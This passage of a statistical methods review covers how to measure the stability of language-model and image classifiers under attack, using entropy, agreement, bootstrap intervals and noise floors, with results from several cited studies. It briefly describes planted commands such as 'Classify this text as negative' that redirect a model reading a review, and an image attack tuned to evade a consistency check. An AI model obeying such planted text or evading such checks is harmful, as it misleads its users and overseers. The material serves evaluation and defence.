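Kappa becomes unreliable when one label dominates almost completely. If an attack makes the model answer "negative" in all 2,000 runs, observed and chance agreement are both 100%, so kappa is zero divided by zero. If one run returns "positive" instead, pairwise agreement is 99.9% and kappa is about zero. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) discusses this "kappa paradox," in which tiny changes in observed or chance agreement can shift kappa widely, even below zero, when the two are close.

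A low kappa can also result from an unbalanced test set. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), three models each labelled the structure of arguments three times. Raw agreement was highest in the legal and everyday texts. But one type of argument dominated those genres, which raised the agreement expected by chance and lowered alpha. Hejabi and colleagues leave out kappa for this reason. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures, which is better for an attack study. The evaluator should also print the label frequencies for each version, so readers can see whether a change in kappa came from the runs or the frequencies.

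### Agreement between inputs of the same class

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, use "consistency" in a different sense. They had language models rephrase the instructions for a classification task, then ran each unaltered text with 30 versions of the instructions at temperature zero. Their "sensitivity" is the normalised entropy of the labels one text receives across the 30 versions, so a high value means low perturbation stability.

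Their "consistency" compares two different texts, x and x′, that have the same correct label:

consistency(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ |p(c) − p′(c)|,

where p and p′ are the label shares of the two texts over the 30 versions. The average covers all pairs within a class. Suppose one positive review is labelled "positive" with 27 of the 30 versions and another with 18. The shares are 90% and 60%, so the consistency of the pair is 70%. Unlike sensitivity and the other measures of agreement, this one requires the correct labels.

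A model that guesses at random has high sensitivity and high consistency, because every text gets roughly the same even spread of labels. A model that always gives the same label also has high consistency, but its sensitivity is low. Consistency in this sense is therefore uninformative without sensitivity and accuracy. Errica and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.03 between sensitivity and consistency when they excluded cases where sensitivity was below 0.05.

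Sensitivity and consistency can differ in practice. When Llama 3 70B sorted scientific abstracts into seven fields with a simple prompt, its sensitivity was only 0.04, but its consistency was 0.48. Rewording the instructions rarely changed a label, yet abstracts from the same field often received different labels. An evaluator who looked only at sensitivity would have judged the classifier very stable, although its F1 score was 0.63.

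High sensitivity can indicate a fault in the instructions. In a task that sorted questions by the kind of answer they require, the ten questions with the highest sensitivity all asked for dates, such as "When was the telephone invented?" The correct class was "Number", but the instructions had not made this clear. After the researchers added a sentence saying that dates belong to that class, correct labels on these ten questions rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. They tested the new sentence on the same questions that led them to add it, so the gain on other questions about dates may be smaller.

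## Reading accuracy, entropy and agreement together

An evaluator has to read entropy and agreement together with accuracy because a model can be consistently wrong. Accuracy also limits the values entropy and agreement can take, and when it is near a floor or ceiling, their possible range can be too narrow to distinguish the models.

### How much room accuracy leaves

Consider a model that answers a four-option question six times: three times correctly, twice with one wrong option and once with another. Half the answers are right, and a 50–50 split between right and wrong has an entropy of 1 bit. The wrong answers split 2–1, which has an entropy of 0.918 bits, but this applies to only half the runs and so adds 0.459. The total is 1.459 bits. Claude Shannon made this way of adding up a requirement for any measure of uncertainty in *Mathematical Theory of Communication*, using the same proportions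 as an example. In general, if a share a of an input's runs is correct,

H = h(a) + (1 − a) × (entropy of the wrong labels),

where h(a) = −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a) is the entropy of a two-way split.

With two labels there is only one wrong label, so the last term is zero and H = h(a). A review's entropy then depends only on how often the model labels it correctly, so entropy adds nothing if that share is known for every review. Entropy is useful when only the average accuracy is known, because an average of 50% could mean that the model gets every review right half the time, which gives high entropy, or that it gets half the reviews right every time, which gives zero entropy.

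For a test set with average accuracy ā and K possible labels, the limit is

mean item entropy ≤ h(ā) + (1 − ā) log(K − 1).

A model reaches the maximum entropy for its mean accuracy when it is equally accurate on every input and spreads its wrong answers evenly over the other labels. This limit is a case of Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to entropy, and *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) gives it in the same form. By similar reasoning, pairwise agreement over many runs can't fall below ā² + (1 − ā)²/(K − 1), where ā is mean accuracy and K is the number of labels.

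| Accuracy | Highest item entropy, two labels | Highest item entropy, four labels | Lowest agreement, two labels | Lowest agreement, four labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 100% | 100% |
| 98% | 0.14 | 0.17 | 96% | 96% |
| 50% | 1 | 1.79 | 50% | 33% |
| 25% | 0.81 | 2 | 62.5% | 25% |
| 2% | 0.14 | 1.69 | 96% | 32% |
| 0% | 0 | 1.58 | 100% | 33% |

The opposite extreme, possible at every accuracy, is an entropy of zero and an agreement of 100%. A model reaches it when its label for each input never changes between runs, whether that label is right or wrong.

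At the ceiling, then, entropy and agreement can't rank models that have indistinguishable accuracy. The same is true at the floor when there are two labels. A model with 2% accuracy has at least 96% agreement, so calling its labels "highly consistent under attack" just restates the accuracy. With ten runs on each of 200 reviews, the range of possible entropy is even narrower. Only 40 of the 2,000 labels are correct, and if they fall on 40 different reviews, the mean item entropy is 0.09 bits.

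Small differences in accuracy also matter when accuracy is near zero. In an earlier example, two models got 2 and 6 labels right out of 200, which limits their entropy to 0.08 and 0.19 bits. The second could therefore have twice the entropy of the first just because it is right slightly more often. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) give a similar warning in *The Illusion of Robustness*, a study of how meaningless text placed before a question changes a model's answers. One model changed very little on a hard test, but its accuracy started at only 3.8%, so it had little room to get worse.

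Entropy can vary much more when accuracy is at chance level, or at zero with several labels. A model that gets every four-option question wrong has an entropy of 0 bits if it always picks the same wrong option for a given question, as it might if the attack steers it towards a chosen answer. Its entropy is 1.58 bits if it picks among the three wrong options at random.

### Three models at 50%

Suppose an attack leaves three models with 50% accuracy on 200 film reviews, half positive and half negative. The constant model labels every review "positive". The guessing model picks a label at random for each review in every run. The split model gives the same labels in every run, and they are right for half of each class and wrong for the other half.

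| | Constant | Guessing | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pooled entropy | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Mean item entropy | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Pairwise agreement | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mutual information between review and label | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

These are long-run values. With only ten runs per review, the guessing model's item entropy would come out slightly too low.

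Each measure gives two of the three models the same value:

| Pair of models | Measures that separate them | Measures that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and guessing | Pooled entropy, item entropy, agreement | Mutual information |
| Constant and split | Pooled entropy, mutual information | Item entropy, agreement |
| Guessing and split | Item entropy, agreement, mutual information | Pooled entropy |

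An evaluator therefore needs at least two measures. Pooled entropy combined with either item entropy or pairwise agreement separates all three models. Item entropy and pairwise agreement together do not, because both fail to distinguish the same pair. If a paper reports "entropy and consistency" and the entropy is item entropy, both numbers measure repeatability, though they may seem to measure different things. Neither would show that a model had started to give every review the same label.

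When the correct labels are available, accuracy by class can replace pooled entropy here. The constant model is right on 100% of positive reviews and 0% of negative ones, while the other two are right on 50% of each. A chart of accuracy by review doesn't distinguish the constant model from the split model unless it also shows each review's class, because both models are always right on 100 reviews and always wrong on 100.

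None of the three models is useful as a classifier under this attack, despite the split model's high mutual information. But the split model's errors are the easiest to investigate, because it misclassifies the same 100 reviews in every run and an evaluator can look for what they have in common.

### Four patterns

Real models fall between these extremes, but their results usually resemble one of four patterns.

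| Pattern | Accuracy | Pooled entropy | Mean item entropy | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | High | Close to that of the correct labels | Near 0 | Near 100% |
| Stable and wrong | Low | Usually well above 0 | Near 0 | Near 100% |
| Unstable | Often near chance, sometimes higher | At least as high as item entropy | High | Low |
| Collapsed onto one label | That label's share of the correct labels | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 100% |

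The combination of accuracy, entropy and agreement can suggest how an attack works. The planted commands that Li and Shan studied always named the wrong class. On a balanced set, a model that followed every command would be stable across runs, with 0% accuracy and a pooled entropy of 1 bit. If the attacker instead planted "Classify this text as negative" in every review, a model that followed the command would label every review "negative", giving 50% accuracy and zero pooled entropy on the same set.

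Comparing the accuracy of single runs with the accuracy of the majority label helps show whether an unstable model is guessing. If the model has a 60% chance of being right on each review, single runs score 60%, but the majority label approaches 100% as runs are added. If the model is guessing, adding runs does not make the majority label more accurate.

When the instability comes from rewording the instructions, Errica and colleagues suggest checking whether the rewording affects different texts of the same class in the same way. If it does, it is causing the same mistakes throughout the class, and the instructions probably need work. If it doesn't, the problem may be the classifier. Removing the instability doesn't necessarily remove the errors. In one of their three-class tasks, adding an example of each class to the prompt made the labels from Mixtral, an open model, depend much less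 on the wording (sensitivity fell from 0.20 to 0.02), but its F1 score slipped from 0.67 to 0.65.

A test set can mix several patterns that averages hide, so counting the reviews that show each pattern is also useful. For the shared example from the previous section, we assume that the usual clean label is correct and call a review stable if at least nine of its ten runs agree.

| | Stable and right | Stable and wrong | Unstable | Accuracy |
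|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 180 | 0 | 20 | 94% |
| Attacked | 140 | 40 | 20 | 72% |

The attack moves 40 reviews from stable and right to stable and wrong. The counts are rough near the cutoff because a review that the model labels correctly 80% of the time will still get nine or ten correct labels in 38% of ten-run samples.

### When agreement adds to a model's confidence

Repeated runs cost money, so agreement should add information that a cheaper measure doesn't. Kalita and Singh (2026) tested whether it does in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* They used image classifiers, which give a probability for every class in a single pass. They altered each image in six mild ways, such as rotating it by two degrees or blurring it slightly, and recorded how often the label stayed the same. Their consistency score averages this label stability with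 a measure of how little the classifier's confidence changed.

On unattacked images, the consistency score was worse at detecting errors than the classifier's highest class probability. It ranked a correct prediction above a wrong one 82% of the time, compared with 88% for the probability and 70% for label stability alone. The extra passes also made the check 8 to 15 times slower.

The explanation involves the margin, which is the gap between the classifier's raw scores for its top two classes. An alteration can flip the label only if it moves the scores far enough to close that gap. Kalita and Singh prove that a flip requires

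margin ≤ √2 × (size of the movement in the scores).

The original output already contains the margin, so consistency can help only if correct and wrong predictions with the same original output tend to move by different amounts. There was little such difference on ordinary images. Among images with similar margins, the size of the movement ranked a correct prediction above a wrong one 51.5% of the time, about chance.

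Attacks are an exception because they can make a classifier confident in the wrong class. Kalita and Singh used a gradient-based attack that changed each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range. Given one clean and one attacked image, the consistency score identified the attacked one 83% of the time. The highest probability identified it 37% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

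An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, but with less success at changing the prediction. When the attacker also tried to keep the wrong label stable, with a pixel limit of 4/255, the score picked out the attacked image only 9% of the time, because attacked images had become more stable than clean ones. But only 6% of these attacks changed the prediction, compared with 98% when the attacker ignored stability. This is encouraging, but Kalita and Singh tried only one attack of this kind, and a better one might both change the prediction and evade the check.

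It isn't clear how far any of this applies to language models. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) gives some evidence from a text model that chooses among named options. The model was right on 67.7% of a mix of clean and attacked inputs. Withholding the 20% of inputs whose answers depended most on the order of the options raised accuracy on the rest to 73.1%, and withholding those with the lowest top probability raised it to 73.4%. Withholding those whose answers shifted most when the option names were deleted from the text worked best, raising accuracy to 79.5%. This is presumably because deleting the names undoes attacks that plant them.

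Kalita and Singh found something similar on noisy images. The most useful single alteration was slight blurring, which removes some of the noise. A perturbation that partly reverses the attack may therefore reveal more than a generic paraphrase. Their results also suggest that evaluators who have label probabilities should check whether agreement adds any information beyond those probabilities.

Kalita and Singh also show that stable errors can arise without an attack. One classifier of retinal scans kept its label under 91% of the alterations but was only 63% accurate, and it recognised 12% of the scans showing drusen, a type of deposit in the eye. Drusen made up 8% of its training images but 25% of the test set. Across the retinal models, correcting for such mismatches closed about 40% of the gap between consistency and accuracy. Kalita and Singh then reproduced the effect by removing 98%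 of the bird and cat pictures from another training set. The new classifier recognised birds and cats 9% of the time but kept its labels for them under 82% of the alterations. An evaluator who finds stable errors under attack should therefore check accuracy by class on the clean inputs before attributing the errors to the attack.

### Comparing two models

Ten runs on each of 200 reviews give 2,000 labels, but usually much less information than 2,000 independent labels would. The split model's last nine runs on a review, for example, only repeat the first. Treating its 2,000 labels as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 points for its accuracy, when the correct figure is 3.5. For the guessing model, 1.1 points is correct. Treating runs as independent therefore underestimates the standard error most for the most stable models. Miller recommends averaging the runs on each question and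 computing the standard error from those averages.

Some evaluators make the opposite mistake and use only the spread between whole runs as their error bar. The split model scores exactly 50% in every run, so its error bar would have zero width. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between runs on one question.

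Repeating the test reveals only the second part. A different sample of 200 reviews might contain more that the split model gets wrong, and more runs on the same sample would not show this.

The bootstrap accounts for both parts and works for every measure discussed so far. The evaluator draws 200 reviews at random from the original 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. All the runs for each drawn review are included, clean and attacked, from both models. The evaluator then recomputes the comparison. After about 1,000 repetitions of the draw and calculation, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. The bootstrap is particularly useful for pooled entropy and mutual information, which aren't averages over reviews and so have no simple standard error formula.

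If several inputs are related, the evaluator should resample them as a group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this with the paraphrases of one question, and the software library *evalci* has a function for it. Ignoring the groups can cause large errors. In a check reported in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), intervals based on individual items indicated a difference 38% to 46% of the time when the nominal rate was 5%. Resampling whole groups brought this down to about 8.5%, which is still too high, as can happen when groups are few or unequal in size. A variant called the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every group but randomly reweights its deviations, came close to 5%.

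Both models should label the same reviews, so that the evaluator can subtract their results review by review. This largely cancels out differences in how hard the reviews are. Wang gives an example using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With separate error bars and one run per problem, two typical models must differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable. Either pairing the problems or averaging many runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. These figures are for correctness, and Wang didn't test whether entropy or agreement would show a similar gain.

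In an attack study, each model also needs its own clean baseline. Consider the mean item entropies of two models:

| | Clean | Attacked | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 0.10 bits | 0.30 bits | 0.20 bits |
| Model F | 0.28 bits | 0.32 bits | 0.04 bits |

The models look equally unstable under attack, but the attack destabilised E far more, since F was unstable already. For review i, the quantity to average is

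Dᵢ = (attacked entropy of E − clean entropy of E) − (attacked entropy of F − clean entropy of F).

If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits over 200 reviews, the standard error of their mean is 0.035 bits. The gap of 0.16 bits then has a 95% interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.23 bits.

Accuracy still affects how to interpret such a rise, because it limits how high entropy can be. With two labels, a model that is 94% accurate on clean reviews can have a mean item entropy of at most 0.33 bits, while at 50% accuracy the limit is 1 bit. Some rise in entropy is therefore likely whenever an attack lowers a model's accuracy from near 100%. Comparing the rise between models is fairest when they have similar accuracy both before and after the attack.

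Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier numbers. In one example, a model's chance of being right at temperature 1 is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across true-or-false questions. The variance between questions is 1/12, and the variance between runs is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so the variance between runs disappears but the variance between questions triples to 1/4. With one run per question, the total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures. With ten runs per question, the total falls to 1/12 + 1/60 = 0.1 at temperature 1 but stays at 1/4 at temperature zero. The standard error is therefore 37% smaller at temperature 1.

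Comparing more than two models raises the risk of false alarms. Six models form 15 pairs, and 15 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 54% of the time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions and found that claims that one model was better than another held up only when the analysis both paired the models' results by question and corrected for the number of comparisons. *evalci* can correct for this with Holm's method, which tests the smallest of the 15 p-values against 0.05/15, the next against 0.05/14, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

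### Subtracting a noise floor

Flip rates and all other measures that ignore the direction of each change include random variation, so they are usually above zero even when an attack does nothing. Suppose a model is right half the time on a review both before and after an attack. With 20 runs of each version, the two observed accuracies will still differ by about 13 points on average.

Zhang and colleagues had to deal with this because they measured the average size of the change on each question, whether up or down, and also the average drop among the worst-affected 10% of questions. They ran each question 20 times alone and twice after each of ten meaningless texts, which makes 20 runs on each side. They then estimated how large their measures would be if the texts had no effect:

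1. For each question, take the 20 runs without added text.
2. From these runs alone, draw one group of 20 to stand for the baseline and ten groups of two to stand for the ten texts, all with replacement.
3. Compute the measure as if these groups were the real data.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and average the results to get the noise floor.
5. Subtract the noise floor from the value observed in the real experiment.

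The noise floor can make up a large part of the measured accuracy loss. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the worst-affected tenth of questions appeared to lose 36.8 points of accuracy. The noise floor was 10.6 points, and subtracting it leaves a loss of 26.2.

The same method works for a flip rate. In the shared film review example, the majority label changes on 30% of the reviews. To find the noise floor, the evaluator draws two groups of ten, with replacement, from each review's ten clean runs and checks whether their majority labels differ. Nearly all the false flips come from the 20 reviews that split 6–4, which flip about 39% of the time if ties are broken at random. The noise floor for the whole set is about 4%, so most of the 30% is a real effect.

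Zhang and colleagues describe this as a noise-floor correction, not an unbiased estimate. It can subtract too much when a change is already large, because noise then adds little to the measured size. It can also subtract too little. If a review gets the same label in all ten clean runs, every resampled group will be unanimous, even though the model might give another label in 5% of future runs. The evaluator should therefore publish the raw value, the floor and the difference.

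Selecting the worst-affected inputs also inflates the measured drop, because some are selected through bad luck. As well as the noise-floor method, Zhang and colleagues tried using half the runs to pick the worst tenth of inputs and the other half to measure their drop, averaging over 200 random splits. For GPT-5.4 this gave a drop of 29.0 points, reasonably close to the 26.2 from the noise-floor method and well below the raw 36.8.

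### What to report

A reader needs the following to interpret the results or check them:

- the exact model version, the temperature, how the seeds were set, and the number of runs per input for each version of the text
- the number of inputs and, if some are related, the number of groups, which Miller recommends printing side by side
- the changes the attacker could make, the number of attempts, and whether the failed attempts are included
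- every perturbation used to measure stability, since the choice can alter the ranking (when Kalita and Singh ranked models with one alteration instead of six, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.44)
- clean and attacked accuracy with intervals, accuracy by class, and the score from always giving the most common label
- pooled entropy, the entropy of the correct labels and mean item entropy, with the unit and the number of possible labels
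- the formula used for agreement, and the number of inputs with each split of labels
- the flip rate between clean and attacked versions, with its noise floor
- differences between models, paired by input, with their intervals and the number of comparisons made
- refusals and unreadable answers for each model and version, and the rule for counting them
- which measures and cutoffs the evaluator chose before seeing the results
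- the label from every run, which lets others apply a different measure without paying for the runs again

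## What studies found when they measured stability as well as accuracy

There seems to be no published study that used label entropy and agreement between runs because an attack had pushed every model to the same accuracy. The nearest studies either report both measures but vary the input harmlessly, or use prompts meant to mislead a model but measure stability another way. One of them includes nine models that gave almost no correct answers, so it comes closest to testing what entropy adds when accuracy is near zero.

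### Entropy and agreement side by side

*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) pairs entropy with agreement most explicitly. It tests models that take audio input and varies things that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the speaker's gender. It then reports Fleiss' kappa and the entropy of a model's answers to one question across these conditions.

A third measure, the average pairwise entropy shift, compares a question's entropy under different conditions, such as female and male voices. Like any comparison of entropies, it misses a swap of labels. If a model always answers A to a female voice and always B to a male one, the shift is zero even though every answer changed, so the measure needs to be used alongside kappa.

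Zhang and colleagues, in their study of models' values, also report accuracy, consistency and entropy for the same runs, again without an attack.

Neither measure means much without a baseline. Errica and colleagues compared Llama 3 with two artificial classifiers on the task of sorting questions by the kind of answer they require. One classifier randomly swapped Llama 3's labels half the time, and the other chose every label at random. With 30 rewordings of the instructions, Llama 3's combination of sensitivity and consistency was quite different from that of either classifier. But consistency alone, which they define as how similarly the model treats two texts of the same class, did not distinguish Llama 3 from the fully random classifier.

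### Rewording the question

*Same Question, Different Answers* has the largest set of results on harmless rewording. It covers 13 models, four from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1) and nine smaller open ones from the Llama and Qwen families. All are well behind current models, so the patterns are more useful than the individual scores. The questions came from SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics).

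GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, following hints such as "reorder the clauses" or "be formal". The researchers discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, then any that failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. Every model answered at temperature zero. Answers to the factual questions were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, while the main results for mathematics use only correct and incorrect.

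The table gives the range across the 13 models, run without extended reasoning. The change in accuracy compares the label for the original wording with the majority label across the rewordings. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which those two labels differ. An entropy of 1 would mean a different label for every wording.

| | Change in accuracy (points) | Mismatch rate | Questions with mixed labels | Mean entropy |
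|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | −3.4 to +0.1 | 2% to 22% | 4% to 47% | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| TruthfulQA | −4.2 to +3.4 | 9% to 23% | 21% to 47% | 0.09 to 0.20 |
| GSM8K | −3.3 to +1.5 | 3% to 18% | 15% to 48% | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | −4.7 to +3.8 | 4% to 23% | 6% to 32% | 0.03 to 0.14 |

Qwen 3 1.7B's gains and losses on TruthfulQA cancelled out. It answered 16.9% of the original questions correctly, and its majority label was also correct on 16.9%, but the label changed on 23.1% of the questions. About 5.7% went from right to wrong, and the same share went from wrong to right. On the remaining 11.7% or so, the model switched between a wrong answer and no answer, which doesn't affect accuracy.

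Instability also shows in the gap between how often a model is right under every wording of a question and how often it is right under at least one. GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording, 58.5% under every wording, and 85.7% under at least one. The researchers interpret the 85.7% as knowledge that the model has but doesn't reliably use. Like all-runs agreement, the last two figures depend on how many wordings there are.

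Some of the rewordings may also have changed the question. Five people checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks 92.4% of the time on GSM8K and up to 98.0% elsewhere. GSM8K questions had 8.44 rewordings on average. If 7.6% of rewordings were faulty and the faults were independent, about half of the questions would have at least one. Faults probably cluster on awkward questions, and not every fault changes the answer, so the real share should be lower. But a single faulty rewording can still give a question mixed labels, so the figures in that column could be substantially too high.

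The mismatch rate is safer because one bad rewording seldom changes the majority answer. When the researchers also required GPT-5 to approve each GSM8K rewording, agreement with people rose to about 97.7%, while the mismatch rate for Llama 3 8B fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. For GPT-4.1 it fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, which is only 1.1 points but about a third of the original rate.

The study reports no repeated runs of identical questions. Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs from a hosted service, so some of the changes in the OpenAI models' answers may not be due to wording. Two tables also give different figures for the share of GSM8K arithmetic questions that GPT-4.1 got right under every wording, 70.0% and 87.2%. The higher figure doesn't fit the main results, in which 15% of questions got mixed labels, leaving at most 85% that could have been right every time.

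How the evaluator defines a label can matter more than which model is under test. For the mathematics questions, the researchers computed entropy twice, first with the labels "right" and "wrong" and then with each numerical answer as its own label. These are the results for MATH-500:

| | Accuracy | Entropy of right/wrong | Entropy of the answers | Share of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
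| Llama 3 8B | 30.0% | 0.10 | 0.56 | 60.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.8% | 0.11 | 0.42 | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 0.04 | 0.13 | 90.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 96.2% |

Llama 3 8B looks fairly steady when entropy is calculated from whether each answer is correct, because the model is usually wrong under every wording. Entropy calculated from the answers themselves shows that it gives many different wrong answers. The two measures differ most for the least accurate models, and a strong attack is likely to make a model inaccurate. When there are more than two possible answers, entropy should therefore be calculated from the answers rather than from their correctness.

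### Nine models with almost no correct answers

On SimpleQA, nine of the 13 models answered at most 5% of the original questions correctly. It is hard to tell from accuracy which of these models is better, but their entropies differ by a factor of nine.

| | Accuracy | Declined to answer | Mixed labels | Entropy | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.0% | 96% | 8% | 0.04 | 0.3 |
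| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.4% | 97% | 5% | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9% | 96% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 1.1% | 69% | 47% | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.7% | 56% | 43% | 0.17 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.0% | 50% | 36% | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.5% | 55% | 33% | 0.13 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4.2% | 35% | 35% | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 5.0% | 35% | 38% | 0.15 | 0.6 |

The three models with the lowest entropy declined to answer at least 95% of the time across all the rewordings. A model that nearly always gives the same label can't have much entropy, so ranking these models by entropy would mostly rank them by how often they decline.

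The last column corrects for this with an approximate Fleiss' kappa, calculated here from the published label shares and the published chance that two wordings of a question get different labels. For Qwen 2.5 7B, that chance is 3%. Labels drawn at random from the model's overall mix would differ 5.8% of the time, so kappa is 1 − 3/5.8, or about 0.5. For the three models that mostly decline, rounding in the published figures could shift kappa by almost 0.1, but not enough to change their order.

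After the correction, Qwen 3 0.6B goes from one of the most stable models to the least stable. It rarely attempted an answer, and whether it did depended heavily on the wording. Llama 3.1 8B declined about as often but was much more consistent about which questions it attempted. Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 1.7B are equally stable after the correction, although Qwen 3 1.7B has nine times the entropy of Qwen 2.5 7B.

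These results do not rank the models by how well they keep a correct answer, because the models gave so few correct answers. Qwen 2.5 7B got about five of 1,124 original questions right, and its majority label was wrong on two of those. The labels also count all wrong answers as the same, so a model that named a different wrong person under each wording would count as perfectly stable. The entropies therefore probably understate how much the answers varied.

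A model can also appear to improve because it declines to answer less often. When the researchers had seven models write rewordings of a SimpleQA question before answering it, six gave more correct answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but it also declined much less often, and its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1 did improve slightly by that measure, from 44% to 45%.

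### Meaningless text before the question

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang and colleagues (not the group that studied values) put about 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of test questions. This is also harmless variation, because they generated the words at random and kept every text whether or not it caused errors. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four sets, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

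Instability here is the average absolute change in a question's accuracy, and worst-tail degradation is the average drop in accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Each pair in the table gives instability first and worst-tail degradation second, both in percentage points with the noise floor subtracted. The second column gives the largest change in overall accuracy, in either direction, on any of the four sets.

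| | Largest change in accuracy | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 / 10.0 | 4.9 / 12.2 | 1.4 / 4.3 | 2.4 / 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1 | 4.6 / 26.2 | 6.2 / 21.7 | 3.1 / 18.8 | 2.3 / 7.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.9 | 4.3 / 19.7 | 5.6 / 22.7 | 1.0 / 5.4 | 3.1 / 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.9 | 4.8 / 15.9 | 3.0 / 7.7 | 1.2 / 4.2 | 6.9 / 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.1 | 5.4 / 21.4 | 6.6 / 22.7 | 2.5 / 15.6 | 4.7 / 20.7 |
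| Mistral Large 3 | 3.6 | 8.3 / 47.3 | 11.3 / 53.2 | 2.7 / 12.2 | 9.6 / 51.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 | 3.6 / 15.3 | 1.2 / 8.5 | 0.8 / 3.3 | 1.8 / 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8.5 | 5.9 / 17.6 | 13.6 / 21.5 | 3.1 / 10.6 | 7.0 / 34.4 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro did not change to one decimal place, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by almost 20 points. Across the models, the most improved and most damaged tenths of questions accounted for 88.3% of the total change.

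Adding meaningless text to a question can help a model as well as harm it. One question asked which of several "vowels" has no vertical axis of symmetry, although the options included the consonants Z and X. GPT-5.4 chose Z without the added text and E, the correct answer, with it. On another question, it correctly calculated 22 ÷ 2 + 9 as 20 without the text but got 19 with it.

The MMLU-Pro results are the best example in these studies of models that have similar accuracy but differ in stability. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 80.2%, 81.2% and 81.7% without the added text, but their instability was 2.4, 4.6 and 5.9 points. The difference between the two GPT models is clearest in the worst tail. When Zhang and colleagues used separate runs to pick the worst questions and to measure the loss on them, GPT-5.5 lost 12.0 points (95% interval 5.8 to 18.4) and GPT-5.4 lost 29.0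 (19.9 to 38.1).

High instability can accompany a gain in accuracy. Gemini had the highest instability in the table, 13.6 points on GPQA, but its overall accuracy there rose by 8.5 points. Mistral Large 3 was nearly as unstable on the same questions, and its overall accuracy fell by 3.0 points. An evaluator needs the worst-tail figure, or at least the direction of the changes, to tell these cases apart.

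Low instability isn't always good either. Zhang and colleagues warned of a possible floor effect for GPT-4.1, which had 3.8% accuracy and an instability of only 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam. A question's accuracy can't change by more than the sum of its values before and after text is added, so the average change can't exceed 3.8 + 3.6 = 7.4 points. The worst-tail figure can't exceed 38, which would require all the correct answers to be in one tenth of the questions and the added text to make every one wrong. GPT-4.1's figures are well below both limits, so the floor doesn't force them to be this low. But its instability is hard to compare with GPT-5.5's, because GPT-4.1's can't exceed 7.4 while GPT-5.5's, at 12.9% accuracy, could reach 26.

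The affected questions differed almost completely from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. The 10% of questions most affected in one model overlapped by 9% with the same group in another (questions in both groups divided by questions in either), compared with about 5% expected by chance. Splitting one model's runs into two halves gave an average correlation of 0.73 between the halves, so noise doesn't explain the differences between models. A set of unstable questions collected with one model is therefore of little use for testing another.

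Even for a single model, which questions are affected depends on the added text. Ten tokens of invented words were enough to make GPT-5.4 measurably unstable, but the resulting changes had a correlation of only 0.08 with those from 10,000 tokens. Replacing the invented words with random web pages, random tokens, or earlier questions and answers affected some of the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro.

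GPT-5.4's uncertainty on a clean question somewhat predicted how much its results changed when text was added. Zhang and colleagues measured this uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct runs without added text. When they used separate clean runs to calculate uncertainty and the size of the change, the correlation was 0.21 on a log-odds scale, about half of what was achievable given the noise. Using the same clean runs for both inflated the correlation to 0.66. Uncertainty hardly predicted the direction of the change, and other models' judgments of how ambiguous the question was predicted neither size nor direction.

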